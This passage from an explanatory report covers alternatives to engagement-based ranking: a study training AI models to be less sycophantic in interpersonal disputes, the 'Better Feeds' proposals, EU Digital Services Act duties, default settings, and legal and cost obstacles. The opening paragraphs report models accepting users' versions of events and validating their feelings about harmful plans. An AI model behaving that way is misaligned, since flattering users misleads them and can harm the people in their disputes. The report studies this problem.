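The first and third rows count only answers that clearly endorsed or criticised the user. Training examples made with one of the four models, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, also worked on a Qwen model four times as large. Training a model only to stay neutral did not solve the problem, because the model still accepted the user's version of events and validated their feelings about harmful plans.

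After training, the smaller Qwen model also criticised more people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the right. Some versions answered as if they were one of the people in the dispute and described their own hurt feelings. Fixing this took an extra round of training. The simulated people may reflect the model's stereotypes, and the researchers did not test the trained models on real users.

### The "Better Feeds" proposals

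Outside pressure could push companies towards other targets. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, set out proposals for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre in Washington. They argue that the law should aim at the target itself, since bans on personalisation would also rule out many good feeds. In the United States, they would require platforms to:

- publish the data that their rankings use and the approximate weight of each signal
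- publish how they measure long-term value to users and how they judge the teams that design the ranking
- offer an easily accessible feed optimised for long-term value, and make it the default for children
- keep some users out of design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them.

Outside the United States, they would make long-term value the default for everyone.

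The year-long comparison addresses the problem Facebook and YouTube had with misleading early test results. Publishing the measures used to judge teams would show whether a company's stated goals match what it rewards staff for. Moehring and colleagues want an auditor to check these measures too, because a company could otherwise publish one set and use another.

The proposal's main weakness is its definition of long-term value. It describes this as what users would want after careful thought, and treats widespread regret as a sign that a platform is failing to provide it. But it lets each platform decide how to measure long-term value, and lists daily active use among the possible measures. A company could therefore comply with the disclosure rule by publishing its retention figures. Regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia already survey people about their experiences online, and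 such surveys could provide an independent check.

### Duties under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendation systems. Platforms with over 45 million users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, and undergo independent audits. Article 38 requires these larger platforms to offer a version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling.

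None of these duties sets a target. Moehring and colleagues reviewed the disclosures and found that most platforms listed their signals without saying how much each one mattered. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about weights, and both said that engagement counted most. No platform disclosed how it judged whether its ranking was successful.

The feeds without profiling are mostly chronological or based on very general information about users. They are often hard to find, and few people use them. They protect privacy but cannot use a person's survey answers or past ratings to find better posts. *Better Feeds* instead proposes a better target that may still need personal data. A law could require platforms to offer both kinds of feed, since they suit people with different priorities.

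By March 2025 the European Commission had opened several investigations into recommendation systems but finished none. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Act, but over verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data rather than recommendation systems. Its announcement in February 2026 was more relevant to optimisation targets. It took the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, for reasons including endless scrolling and highly personalised recommendations.

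### Who chooses the target

A common objection to all these alternatives is that they let someone else decide what is good for users. The objection also applies to ranking by engagement, because a company still decides how many likes a reply is worth. Letting users choose seems the best answer, and *Better Feeds* and the proposal for assistants both rely on it. However, most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few per cent of users used ranking controls other than the follow button.

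According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people turned on a setting that hid the number of likes when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. A well-being mode that users must find and switch on would probably reach few of the people it is meant to help, so the choice of default largely determines how many of them use it.

Users could help choose that default. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* describes a study in which 20 young Americans designed a news feed for an imagined person. The participants found their feeds more satisfying than one built for engagement, and their feeds had more reliable sources. They favoured accuracy and diversity but kept some posts for entertainment. The researchers picked people whose behaviour differed from their stated wishes, so the study cannot show how many users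 would want such a feed. Moehring and colleagues suggest giving small groups of users time to discuss what a ranking should do and applying their conclusions to everyone. This would give the company less control over the choice, though a minority could still lose out.

Free speech protections are a bigger obstacle in the United States, where courts have blocked many state laws on social media. For example, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making companies report their policies on hate speech and misinformation. In late 2024, however, a district court let California restrict algorithmic feeds for children. The judge distinguished ranking that expresses a point of view from functional choices such as optimising for time spent. If other courts accept that distinction, a law against maximising children's screen time would be easier to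 defend than one that defines which posts a platform should treat as good.

Companies also object to the cost. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes in a separate commentary that frequent surveys annoy people and give inconsistent answers. Small platforms may also have too few users to detect a change's effects. Meta's results suggest that survey-based ranking can pay for itself, while the independent trials of other rankings produced losses on some platforms and gains on others. Companies have little reason to publish tests that went badly, so the public evidence may be too favourable. A 2024 Minnesota law requires platforms to disclose product experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects they found.
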